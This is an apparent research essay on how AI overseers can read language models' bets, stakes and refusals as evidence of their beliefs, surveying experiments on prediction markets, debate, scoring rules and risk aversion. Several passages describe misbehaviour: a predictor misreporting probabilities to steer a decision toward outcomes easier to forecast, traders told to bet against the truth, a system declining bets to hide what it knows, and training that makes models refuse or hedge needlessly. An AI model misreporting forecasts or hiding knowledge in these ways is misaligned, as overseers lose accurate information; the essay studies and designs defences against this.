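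When sellers know different things, one proposal is for the buyer to send a language model to inspect information before she pays for it. The model can buy further information to help it judge the first offer, but it must also tell her what it learns. For example, suppose a buyer learns that raw legumes are toxic, and her agent learns that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses the second fact only to judge the first and then forgets it, the buyer will eat rice, though boiled legumes would have been better for her.

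### Market making with language models

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version of Hubinger's scheme. One copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, and another copy argued for a change. The exchange ended after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three lay within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues tested 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, and compared the accuracy of the final answer with that of the first.

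| Model family | Average gain on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Average gain on questions about justice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.7 points | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 | +5.0 | −0.9 |

The results varied widely within each family. Qwen3 14B gained 20 percentage points on the justice questions, while the larger of two open-weight GPT models lost 3 points on everyday moral dilemmas. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate improved more over its own baseline in some configurations.

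The experiment provides little evidence about whether a stable price can be trusted. Gho and colleagues prompted the models but did not train them against each other, so the experiment did not test Shah's worry about what training would reward. They also assumed that both copies took part in good faith. Their test for stability was loose. Predictions of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60 would count as settled, even though the answer had changed from no to yes.

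### Ten traders with the same mistakes

A price that many traders accept seems more trustworthy than one that a single trader accepts, but only if the traders don't all make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each copy started with $100 and traded with a logarithmic market maker (liquidity parameter b = 100) for three rounds per question. A copy bought an answer only if its stated confidence in that answer was higher than the price. The questions came from TruthfulQA, and each had one right and one wrong answer.

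The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.70. If k is that correlation, the usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that N traders are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1)k),

which gives about 1.4 for the ten copies. Adding more copies barely helps, since the figure can never exceed 1/k. The market was right 67.6% of the time, against 70.2% for a single copy on its own, and markets of five to forty copies did about equally well.

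Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers that people or other models have rated more highly. They compared versions of the same model before and after this step:

| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
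| Tulu 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B (Princeton) | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton model was close to guessing before preference training, so its low initial correlation may be partly noise. The Tulu results are stronger evidence. Preference training made each model more accurate but also made its copies more alike, so a second copy's agreement added less information. Questions about common misconceptions may exaggerate the problem, because models can pick up the same misconceptions from similar training data.

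The copies usually stated a confidence of 0.9 to 1.0 whether or not they were right. If they share a mistake, they can push the wrong answer's price to about 0.9 and then stop, because none of them is confident enough to pay more. Judy would see a high, steady price that all ten traders had chosen not to change. Mixing different models reduced the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten traders equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of the same model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced it from 0.60 to 0.44 without lowering accuracy.

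Begin and colleagues also added traders instructed to bet against whatever they thought was true. With two honest traders and eight of these adversaries, the market was right 55% of the time. When the adversaries skipped any bet where the price of the right answer was already above 0.65, accuracy rose to 77%, and they skipped almost half their bets. In this market, a skipped bet meant that the price favoured the truth. But the experimenters programmed the rule using the correct answers, so we can't infer that adversaries would skip bets in the same way if they decided for themselves.

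### Scoring predictors against each other

A prediction can also influence the decision it is meant to inform. Suppose Judy is choosing between two ways of fixing a program, the first with a 50% chance of working and the second with 25%. She asks one AI system for both probabilities, applies the fix that looks better, and gives the system a logarithmic score for its forecast of what happens. If it answers honestly, she tries the first fix, and its expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it tells her that the first fix has only a 20% chance, she tries the second and never discovers the lie, because the first goes untested. The system's expected score is then higher, at −0.56, because the second fix's outcome is easier to predict.

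*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) removes a system's incentive to steer decisions toward predictable outcomes by asking two or more systems for forecasts and subtracting the others' average score from each system's own. Making the outcome easier to predict then raises every system's score equally, so no system gains by it. Suppose Judy judges each fix by the more favourable of two forecasts. If one system gives too low a forecast for the first fix and the other is honest, she still tries the first fix, and the dishonest system expects to score 0.22 less than the honest one. Hudson proves that when all the systems know the true probabilities, Judy chooses the best action in every equilibrium. In small simulations with eight possible actions, training with this scoring method kept predictors from learning to steer the decision and reduced steering in predictors that had already learned it.

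The scores add up to zero, and in equilibrium each system expects to score zero. A system that was free to decline would therefore have no reason to take part, and it would decline if forecasting took even a little effort. Judy would have to require forecasts from both systems or pay them a fixed fee for taking part. Hudson's main proof also doesn't cover systems with different information, which is when Judy could learn the most from asking more than one.

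## How language models behave when they can stake or abstain

So far, Alice has mostly decided whether to bet by comparing her credence with a price. Language models don't reliably do this. In experiments where they can choose their stakes or skip a question, models with similar beliefs often make very different choices.

### Larger stakes on safer forecasts

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had language models bet on whether other models would answer questions correctly. Six models first answered 100 math and logic questions, such as whether 9,835,109 is prime, with accuracy ranging from 22% to 97%. Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then predicted which answers would be right. They saw each question and a short description of each answering model, but not its name. Each predictor went through all the questions three times with bets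 and three times without, for a total of 5,400 forecasts in each condition.

In the betting runs, a predictor started with 1,000,000 coins of an invented currency. It picked a side on every forecast and staked between 1 and 100,000 coins at even odds. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and the predictor's stakes in a round could not total more than it had. It received the results after each round.

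Accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The size of the stakes was more informative:

| Stake (coins) | Forecasts | Correct | Average gain per coin at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% | 0.48 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% | 0.52 |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% | 0.78 |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% | 0.98 |

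Timing may explain some of this pattern. The predictors' average holdings grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million by the start of the last round, so they could afford larger bets. Over the same rounds, their accuracy rose from 75% to 87%. Timing might explain the small gap between the first two rows, but it can't explain the 98.8%. Some bets were also easy to recognize as safe, because four of the six answering models were right at least 90% of the time.

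Even the smallest stakes were on good bets, since a predictor that is right 74% of the time at even odds gains, on average, almost half a coin per coin staked. A predictor might still have staked little on these bets because it had 150 to place in each round and safer uses for its coins. The predictors could not decline a bet, so staking one coin was the closest they could come to refusing.

In the first round of its second betting run, Qwen staked one coin on each of its 150 forecasts and was right on 105 of them, or 70%. If Judy had assumed that a minimal stake meant a credence near 0.5, she would have underrated these forecasts. She also couldn't have told from the stakes which forecasts Qwen was most confident in. Qwen may have been waiting to see some results, since it began to bet more in the second round and finished with 6.3 million coins.

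The house in Todasco's pilot had no private information. It always took the other side of the predictor's bet, at the same price, so the predictors had no reason to suspect that it knew more than they did. The results support reading a small stake as a sign of relative doubt under those conditions, but they provide no evidence about how the same models would bet against an informed counterparty.

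### The same forecasts but different bets

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) let models decline to bet in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*. Before each of the tournament's 104 matches, four AI agents searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and chose a virtual stake of $0 to $100. The researchers settled the bets at bookmakers' odds.

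The agents made nearly identical forecasts. All four had the same top pick in 92% of matches. None had a better Brier score than the betting market, which scored 0.469, against 0.471 to 0.483 for the agents. They were all somewhat underconfident, since their top picks won more often than they had predicted. Gemini was the best calibrated, with an average gap of 7 percentage points between its confidence and its results, and Claude the worst, with 12. But their betting differed widely:

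| Agent | Correct top picks | Matches without a bet | Average stake when betting | Correlation of stake with confidence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 31 | $21 | −0.20 | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 49 | $27 | 0.53 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 1 | $84 | 0.54 | +3.7% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 0 | $61 | 0.85 | +10.3% |

ChatGPT and Grok had the same top pick in every match, but Grok bet on every match while ChatGPT declined to bet on almost half. Doubt about who would win is therefore a poor explanation for ChatGPT's refusals.

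The odds are a better explanation for declining to bet. A bookmaker's prices for the three possible results add up to more than 1, here about 1.05 on average. If an agent agrees with the market that a team has a 60% chance, a contract on that team costs about 63 cents and returns 60 cents on average, so the agent should decline. All four agents' probabilities closely followed the market's, so many of the available bets were bad by the agents' own estimates. Grok bet on every match, which looks more like a habit than a sign of greater confidence.

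Claude's bets show why Judy also needs to know the price to interpret a stake. Claude tended to stake more when it was less confident, because it often backed draws and underdogs that it judged the bookmakers had priced too low. This can be sensible, since even an unlikely result is worth backing at a low enough price. In the World Cup study, the best bets were often not the ones the predictor was surest of, whereas in Todasco's pilot they always were, because every price was 0.5.

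The agents may also have declined because they trusted the market's odds more than their own estimates. The odds appeared in all of Claude's forecasts, 92% of ChatGPT's and only 12% of Gemini's, and Gemini passed up only one bet. These figures are consistent with either explanation, and four agents are too few to establish a pattern. The instructions also prohibited refusing to take part, which may have encouraged some agents to bet.

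The returns are weak evidence of skill. Favourites did better in this tournament than their odds implied, so staking $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have returned 10%, about as much as Grok's bets. Claude lost money mainly on its bets against the favourite, which made up 58% of the total. Grok made only five such bets, and they gained 33%.

### Debaters who both expect to win

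Christiano's scheme saves time only if a debater who is likely to lose sometimes declines to bet. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning on a scale from 0 to 100. Prasad and Nguyen called these estimates bets, but the models did not gain or lose anything from them.

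Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances should add up to 100%. The debaters gave themselves an average 73% chance of winning after their opening speeches and 83% by the end. In 62% of the debates, both sides finished above 75%. If each side bought a contract on its own win at the average closing figure, together they would pay $1.67 for a pair that returns $1, and Judy would keep 67 cents. Both would also accept Christiano's 2:1 bet, so she would rarely be able to settle a case without hearing it.

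The overconfidence persisted when each model debated a copy of itself. The models' average confidence rose from 64% to 75%, even though they were told that their opponents were equally capable. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it still rose from 50% to 57%. A prompt to consider why the opponent might win limited the increase to 3 percentage points.

In another version, Prasad and Nguyen told the models that they faced a highly skilled debater, although the opponent was again a copy. The models' opening confidence was 63.9%, almost the same as in the ordinary debates between copies, and it then rose by 7 points, compared with 11 in those debates. The models hardly allowed for a stronger opponent before the debate began, which is when Christiano's Judy would offer them a bet.

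The debating models dated from early 2025, whereas the World Cup agents of 2026 were underconfident. Newer models may be better calibrated, or defending a side may make a model overconfident in a way that forecasting a football match does not. Human debaters also tend to be overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though individual estimates varied far more than the models' did.

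*CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models debate questions about cause and effect. Neither model's confidence ever fell below 60%, and models that defended their answers did not become less confident after criticism. The models had been instructed to be confident, so these figures are weak evidence of what they believed. Models were also more likely to change their answers when their opponent was more confident. If the same is true of bets, Bob could make Alice back down by appearing confident, even if he knew nothing. Debate still corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

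### Answering when a refusal would score better

An exam that deducts points for wrong answers offers a bet on every question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and a refusal earns nothing. Answering is then like buying a contract at a price of

L / (1 + L).

A model should answer only if its credence is at least 0.91 when the penalty is 10 points, or at least 0.99 when the penalty is 100.

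Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models exams of this kind and told them the penalty. The models answered almost every question, however large the penalty was. On one exam of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51% when the penalty was 10 or more. It should have refused nearly all of the questions, but it made the choice its confidence called for only 19% of the time. Among the ten models, this figure ranged from 12% to 62%. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

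When Wang and colleagues used the formula to decide for each model, based on its stated confidence, all ten models scored better on that exam. An overseer might therefore do better to ask for a probability and calculate the bet herself than to let the model choose. She would still need to correct the probabilities, since many were much too high. On the hard exam, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

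Earlier work suggests that models can evaluate a bet but may fail to do so while they are also answering a question. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of graduate-level science questions. When Wu and colleagues replaced the questions with a plain gamble on four options with the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

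Splitting the work into separate prompts helped. The model first answered the question, then estimated its confidence, and finally decided whether to submit the answer. With a penalty of 8 points, GPT-4o's average score on the science questions rose from −3.21 to −0.05. But when the payoffs made even a random guess worthwhile, the same method slightly lowered the models' average scores.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often current models guess. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions, and a model's score on the index rises with each right answer, falls with each wrong one and is unchanged by a refusal. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of a model's wrong answers and refusals that were wrong answers. The lowest rate in one set of the firm's standings was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest in a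 newer set. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92% at its maximum effort setting.

The differences between models don't simply reflect how much they know. In Artificial Analysis's standings, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but an index score of only 46, while Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with 54. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, so the index is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Fable therefore got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined about 10%. Carbon was not among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which scored 66%, so it got at most about 12% wrong and declined at least about 22%.

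A model's willingness to guess can also change quickly from one version to the next. In the same September report, the rate for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra was only 51%, with no loss of accuracy. An overseer who has learned to interpret one model's refusals can't assume that its successor's refusals mean the same thing.

She also can't learn from the hallucination rate how likely Carbon was to have been right when it declined a question. It might have had no idea, or it might have had an answer that it considered 70% likely. Under the index's scoring, a model should answer whenever its credence is above 50%, as with a bet at even odds.

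### Learned caution

Wu and colleagues quote one response in which the model declined to answer despite putting its confidence at 95%. A right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one would lose 8, so it could expect to gain 0.55 points by answering. But it never worked out that average, and reasoned that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain. If Judy saw only the refusal, she would infer a credence below 0.89, the break-even point.

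Safety training may make this kind of caution more common. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, trained a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, to be harmless, helpful and honest. When asked whether it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, the trained model chose risk-averse 98% of the time, far more often than before. It also invested less money in imaginary risky assets, and telling it to love risk did not easily reverse the change. This is one old model, and describing itself as cautious is weaker evidence than declining a bet. But nobody had trained it to avoid gambles, so its caution seems to have been a side effect of the safety training.

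Judy could try to correct for risk aversion by estimating how much a model dislikes risk. However, *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that standard utility functions described the choices of models trained to follow instructions, but not those of models with only their initial training or models trained on human feedback. If no such function fits a model's choices, she can't use the usual formula to turn a refusal into a limit on the model's credence.

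Developers can also make a model cautious on purpose, as *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried this with four open-weight models in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They described a risk-averse character using the proposal's utility function, with α = 0.01 per dollar, and trained each model to act as if that description were always in its context. The character should still accept good gambles, such as a 75% chance of $600 instead of a certain $5.

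The training worked well on the two Gemma models and less well on the two Qwen models when the questions had the usual format. But in a test with gambles close to the point where the character should be indifferent, the larger Gemma model answered without calculating and got every item wrong by being too cautious. An overseer who relied on the value of α that the developers had tried to teach this model would underestimate its credence.

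A prompt can have a similar effect. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), models bid in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. A risk-averse persona moved their bids an average of $1.51 further from that value and made them write about risk much more often. When the experimenters explained why bidding that value was safe, the bids improved without a measurable change in the models' language, so what the models wrote was not a reliable guide to how well they bid.

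Other features of a bet can matter even when the odds stay the same. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a slot machine that paid three times the stake with a probability of 30%, so each bet lost 10% of the stake on average. A model that knew the odds should have stopped immediately. When models could choose their own stakes, they raised the share of their money at risk by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. In this game, a larger stake often reflected the previous result rather than a better chance of winning.

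In a further experiment with two small open-weight models, Lee and colleagues compared a fixed stake with one the model could change every round. With the fixed stake, Llama 3.1 8B bet in only 56 of 100 games, and Gemma 2 9B in only 21. With the adjustable stake, Llama went bankrupt in 82 games, so it must have bet in at least that many. The odds were equally bad in both versions. If Judy saw the refusals under the fixed stake, she might think Llama had recognised a losing bet, but Llama often took the same bet when it could choose the amount.

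### Opponents who may know more

An auction tests one form of caution about other people's information. When bidders have different estimates of an item's value, the highest bidder is often someone who overestimated it. Bidders who ignore this tend to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. Bidding below your estimate to allow for this is called shading.

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model bid against each other in such auctions. The item was worth the same to all three, between $20 and $29, and each saw its own estimate of that value, which could be up to $20 too high or too low. The table gives the average error in the models' bids as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the next-highest bid in a second-price auction.

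| Bidder | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% | 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 15% |

All five models suffered from the winner's curse, and it was stronger in first-price auctions, as it is for people. GPT-5-mini did best. It bid well against rivals when each bidder knew exactly what the item was worth to them, with bids within about 1% of the theoretical ones, but it made much larger errors when the item's value was uncertain.

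These auctions are a weak test of whether models allow for what others know. The clue is so vague that a bidder who sees any figure from $9 to $40 should estimate the value at $24.50. If the clue is $38, learning that both rivals saw lower clues reduces the estimate only from $24.50 to about $24.10. Errors as large as 60% probably come mostly from taking the clue too literally.

A low bid also doesn't prove that a model is accounting for its rivals' information. In second-price auctions where bidders knew their own values, they had no reason to bid below them. GPT-4o still bid too low in 81% of the cases where its bid was noticeably wrong, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in all of its noticeably wrong bids, whereas people usually bid too high.

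*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) comes closer to testing a refusal. It simulates markets for services such as car repairs, where the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't. Customers could protect themselves by looking at how much the seller earned from each service, since a seller who earns more from one service has a reason to recommend it whether or not the customer needs it. Customers run by GPT-5.1 looked mainly at the price, which made them easy to exploit. They also took part in the market substantially more often than people do in similar experiments.

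When playing the customer, GPT-5.1 therefore seems less wary of informed sellers than people are. But staying out of a repair market differs from declining to bet on a claim, and Erlei and Meub did not aim to measure how a customer's credence affects its choice. No published experiment appears to have offered language models bets against an opponent who may know the answer, varied the probability that the opponent knows it, and recorded how often the models refused.

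There is a suitable task that researchers have long used with people. In the "acquiring a company" game, a buyer bids for a firm that is worth 50% more to the buyer than to its owner. Only the owner knows the value, and accepts any bid that covers it. This is Akerlof's used-car problem with the buyer naming the price. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses two versions that could separate general caution from a failure to think about what the owner knows:

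| Firm's value to its owner | Best bid | Bid of a buyer who ignores what acceptance reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1.50 and 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 |
| Between 0.50 and 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

People bid too high in the first version and too low in the second, by more than the last column predicts. A model that was only cautious would bid too low in both versions.

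## Ways to learn whether a refusal comes from doubt or from caution

Comparing the two versions of the company-buying game helps separate explanations for the buyer's behaviour, because we can see whether it changes when the bet does. Judy can do the same when Alice refuses to bet. Suppose Alice has declined to buy a contract from Bob at 0.6. She may doubt the claim, suspect that Bob knows the answer, dislike risk, or have learned in training to avoid bets. Any of these would explain her refusal, but how she responds to a change in the price, the stake or the opponent would depend on which one applies.

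### A forecast that Alice can't decline

Judy can remove the option of refusing by asking Alice for a probability on every claim and applying a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier penalty. Nobody bets against Alice, so she has no opponent to suspect, provided that Judy chose the claims before checking any of them.

Risk aversion can still distort the answer. Suppose Alice has 100 points and logarithmic utility, and loses 80 times the squared error of her forecast. If her credence in a claim is 0.9, she maximizes her expected utility by reporting about 0.81, because the lower report reduces her loss if the claim is false.

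Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, describe a way around this. There are two prizes, and a better score gives the forecaster a better chance of the larger one. In their version, that chance is 1 − (r − x)²/2, where (r − x)² is the Brier penalty for forecast r and outcome x. If Alice's credence is 0.9, she has a 95.5% chance of the larger prize if she reports 0.9, and 95.1% if she reports 0.81. The prizes are the same either way, so she should report 0.9 however much she dislikes risk. The method assumes only that she has a definite credence and prefers a better chance of the larger prize. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found evidence that paying people this way makes them behave as if they were risk-neutral.

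In this example, Alice loses less than half a percentage point by shading her forecast. A difference that small gives a model in training only a weak incentive to be accurate, and the lottery adds noise. A compulsory forecast also hides a lack of evidence that a refusal might have revealed. If Alice has so little evidence that she would buy only below 0.1 and sell only above 0.8, she still has to give a single number, and Judy can't tell it from a firm opinion.

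### Prices drawn at random

Judy can also keep the bet but let a computer set the price. Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, published in 1964. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of what people would pay for AI-generated text, uses it. Participants make a bid, and the system draws a price between $0 and $15. Anyone who bid at least that much buys at the drawn price. The bid determines whether participants buy, but not what they pay. If they bid more than the text is worth to them, they may have to overpay for it.

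For a claim, Alice names the highest price she would pay, m, and the computer draws a price between 0 and 1. With a credence of p, she expects to gain

pm − m²/2,

which is largest when m equals p. If her credence is 0.7, she expects to gain 0.245 by naming 0.7, 0.232 by naming 0.54, and 0.225 by naming 0.9. These are the same incentives as under the Brier score.

Judy sells the contracts, so Alice's expected gain is Judy's expected cost. Still, Alice has only a modest reason to look for more evidence. If her credence is 0.7, learning the answer for certain would raise her expected gain by 0.105 per contract, so she won't check if checking costs more than that. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) shows that the method can fail when participants have to pay for information.

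People also find the rules confusing. *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites earlier work in which the method failed with inexperienced participants. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting it as a list of simple choices. Alice would say whether she would buy at 0.01, at 0.02 and so on. Judy would then pick one of these prices at random and carry out Alice's choice.

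The economist Edi Karni proposed a version in 2009 that also removes the effect of risk aversion. Alice reports a probability r, and the computer draws a number z between 0 and 1. If z is at most r, she wins a prize if the claim is true. If z is higher, she wins the same prize with probability z, whether or not the claim is true. If her credence is 0.7, her overall chance of winning is 74.5% if she reports 0.7, 72.5% if she reports 0.5, and 70% if she reports 1. Every report leads to a gamble, so a cautious agent has no safe option.

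This version also works for some agents that don't maximise expected utility. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) explains that Ramsey's method of measuring credence assumes they do. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome might offer too low a price for a bet, however small the stake, but it would still prefer a better chance of winning the prize.

Hao and Houser (2011) compared two ways of running Karni's method. In one, participants state a number. In the other, z rises on a clock, and participants stop it when they would rather have the lottery than the bet on the claim. The clock version measured beliefs more accurately when enough participants were naive about how the method worked.

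### Offering the other side

An easier test is to ask Alice whether she would sell the contract to Bob at 0.6, the price at which she refused to buy. If her credence is 0.4 and she has no other reason to refuse, she expects to gain 0.2 by selling. If she declines this too, doubt about the claim can't be the whole explanation. Judy still won't know what else is behind the refusals, though, and Alice may refuse both offers because her credence is so close to 0.6 that neither is worth the effort.

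Judy could instead require Alice to name one price at which she will either buy or sell, and let Bob choose which she does. Philosophers imagine a similar arrangement in the Dutch book argument. In the version presented in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, the agent must accept bets of any size at the odds it announces. Its opponent is cunning but has no information about the world that the agent lacks.

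That last condition is essential. Suppose Alice's credence is 0.7 and Bob knows the answer with probability λ. If he knows, he picks the winning side; otherwise he shares her credence and takes whichever side looks better. When λ is 0.5, Alice expects to lose 0.21 per contract even if she quotes 0.7, so Judy would have to compensate her for taking part. When λ is above 0.71, Alice minimizes her expected loss by quoting 1, because Bob then can't take anything from her if the claim is true. Requiring Alice to quote a price to a well-informed opponent can therefore make her look certain when her credence is only 0.7.

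Judy learns more if she lets Alice quote separate buying and selling prices. In the λ model, if Alice's credence is 0.7 and λ is 0.5, her buying price is 0.54 and her selling price is 0.82, which are odds of about 1.17 and 4.67. Suspicion lowers the buying odds and raises the selling odds by the same factor, so it cancels out when Judy multiplies them. The square root of the product is 2.33, which is a credence of 0.7. Judy can then find λ by dividing the buying odds by the selling odds, which gives a quarter. The square root of a quarter is 1 − λ, so λ is 0.5.

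Judy can therefore recover both numbers without random prices, but only if suspicion is the sole reason for the gap. An agent with imprecise credences might quote 0.54 and 0.82 even to a computer. Alice could also quote 0 and 1, which amounts to refusing. If Judy limits the gap to prevent this, Alice again has to expect losses against an informed Bob.

### An opponent who can't know the answer

Judy can test for suspicion more directly by replacing Bob with an opponent who has seen no evidence about the claim, while keeping the price, stake and wording the same. She then loses the benefit of anything Bob knew. She also has to convince Alice that the new opponent is ignorant, and Oechssler and Roomets's urn experiment suggests this may be hard.

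Language models may instead react too little to what they are told about an opponent. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters hardly reacted at first when told to expect a stronger one. If Alice's price stays the same when Judy describes a different opponent, Alice may not have been suspicious, or she may have ignored the description.

A more convincing test would use several values of λ. Judy could let Bob see the answer on a known share of claims and have him bet against Alice whenever he hasn't seen it. If Alice's credence is 0.7 and she reasons correctly about Bob, her highest buying price should fall as follows:

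| Chance that Bob has seen the answer (λ) | Alice's highest price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |

Weak belief and risk aversion don't depend on what Bob has seen, so neither predicts this pattern. Judy must already have the answers to the questions in the test, so she would use it to learn how a model behaves before relying on its refusals elsewhere.

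### Diagnosing one refusal

Suppose Alice will pay up to 0.70 when a computer draws the price, but only 0.54 when Bob is selling. The claim and the number of contracts are the same. If p is her credence and b is her highest price against Bob, the λ model gives

λ = (p − b) / (p(1 − b)) = 0.16 / 0.322 ≈ 0.5.

She could therefore refuse to buy from Bob at 0.6 even with a credence of 0.70 if she believes he has about an even chance of knowing the answer, so Judy should not treat her refusal as a concession.

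The estimate of λ is sensitive to small errors in measuring Alice's credence. If her credence were 0.65, λ would be 0.37, and at 0.75 it would be 0.61. Judy should repeat the comparison over many claims before relying on the estimate.

Judy should also consider other differences between Bob and the computer. Alice will also pay Bob no more than 0.54 if she thinks there is only a 77% chance that he will pay when he loses. Her selling price can show whether she doubts that he will pay or suspects that he knows the answer. Bob pays in advance when she sells, so she should be willing to sell at 0.70 if she only doubts that he would pay later, but should hold out for 0.82 if she suspects he knows. To check for risk aversion, Judy can ask Alice for a forecast and pay her in chances to win a prize. If Alice again answers 0.70, risk aversion is having little effect.

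The λ of 0.5 describes Alice's opinion of Bob, which may be wrong. If she is right, about 54% of claims like this one should turn out true when Bob bets against them. If Judy's records show that 70% do, Bob's bets contain no information and Alice is overestimating him.

The next table gives the expected results if Alice's refusal to buy from Bob at 0.6 has a single cause. Her credence is 0.4 in the weak-belief column and 0.7 in the others. With a trained aversion to betting, she avoids anything that looks like a gamble, however good the odds.

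| Test | Weak belief | Adverse selection | Risk aversion | Trained aversion to betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, paid in chances of a prize | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7, unless she treats it as a bet |
| Buy at 0.6 when a computer drew the price | Refuses | Buys | Refuses if the stake is large | Refuses |
| Buy from Bob at 0.6 with a much smaller stake | Refuses | Refuses | Buys | Refuses |
| Sell to Bob at 0.6 | Sells | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
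| Buy at 0.1 when a computer drew the price | Buys | Buys | Buys | Refuses |

Real refusals can have several causes at once. With a credence of 0.62 and a λ of 0.2, Alice would pay Bob no more than 0.57, so she would refuse a price of 0.6. She would accept that price if her credence were 0.7 with the same λ, or if it stayed at 0.62 but Bob knew nothing. In such cases Judy should measure how much each factor contributes instead of looking for a single cause. A system may also decline to bet to hide what it knows, and these tests may not reveal that.

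### Staking against a pool of forecasters

Running several tests on every refusal would take a lot of resources. Wagering mechanisms ask each member of a group for a forecast and a stake at the same time, so an overseer can see what an agent predicts even when it stakes very little.

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, developed the standard version, the weighted-score mechanism. Each forecast r earns a score of 1 − (r − x)². A player's gain or loss is

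stake × (own score − average score),

where the average covers all the players and gives more weight to those with larger stakes. The gains and losses add up to zero, and nobody can lose more than their stake. A player who expects to do worse than the pool should stake nothing. One who expects to do better should usually stake as much as the rules allow.

In their example, a claim starts with a probability of one half, and three players may each stake between 1 and 10 or stay out. The first knows nothing but enjoys betting, so she stakes 1. The third knows whether the claim is true and stakes 10. The second receives a clue. If the claim is false, the clue disproves it half the time. If the clue doesn't disprove the claim, her credence in it rises to 2/3.

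The second player also stakes 10 if she has proof, but stays out if her credence is 2/3. She stays out because she expects to beat the first player's score by about 0.03 but to fall short of the third player's by 0.22, and the third player's stake counts ten times as much. Her refusal to stake is evidence here that the claim is true, so if Judy sees that the second player has stayed out, she should raise the claim's probability from 1/2 to 2/3.

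Stakes can also affect the forecasts. The first player's credence is 50%, but she does best by reporting about 49%, because she has more to lose when the second player joins in, which happens only when the claim is false. Lambert and colleagues show that this kind of bias becomes small as the number of players grows.

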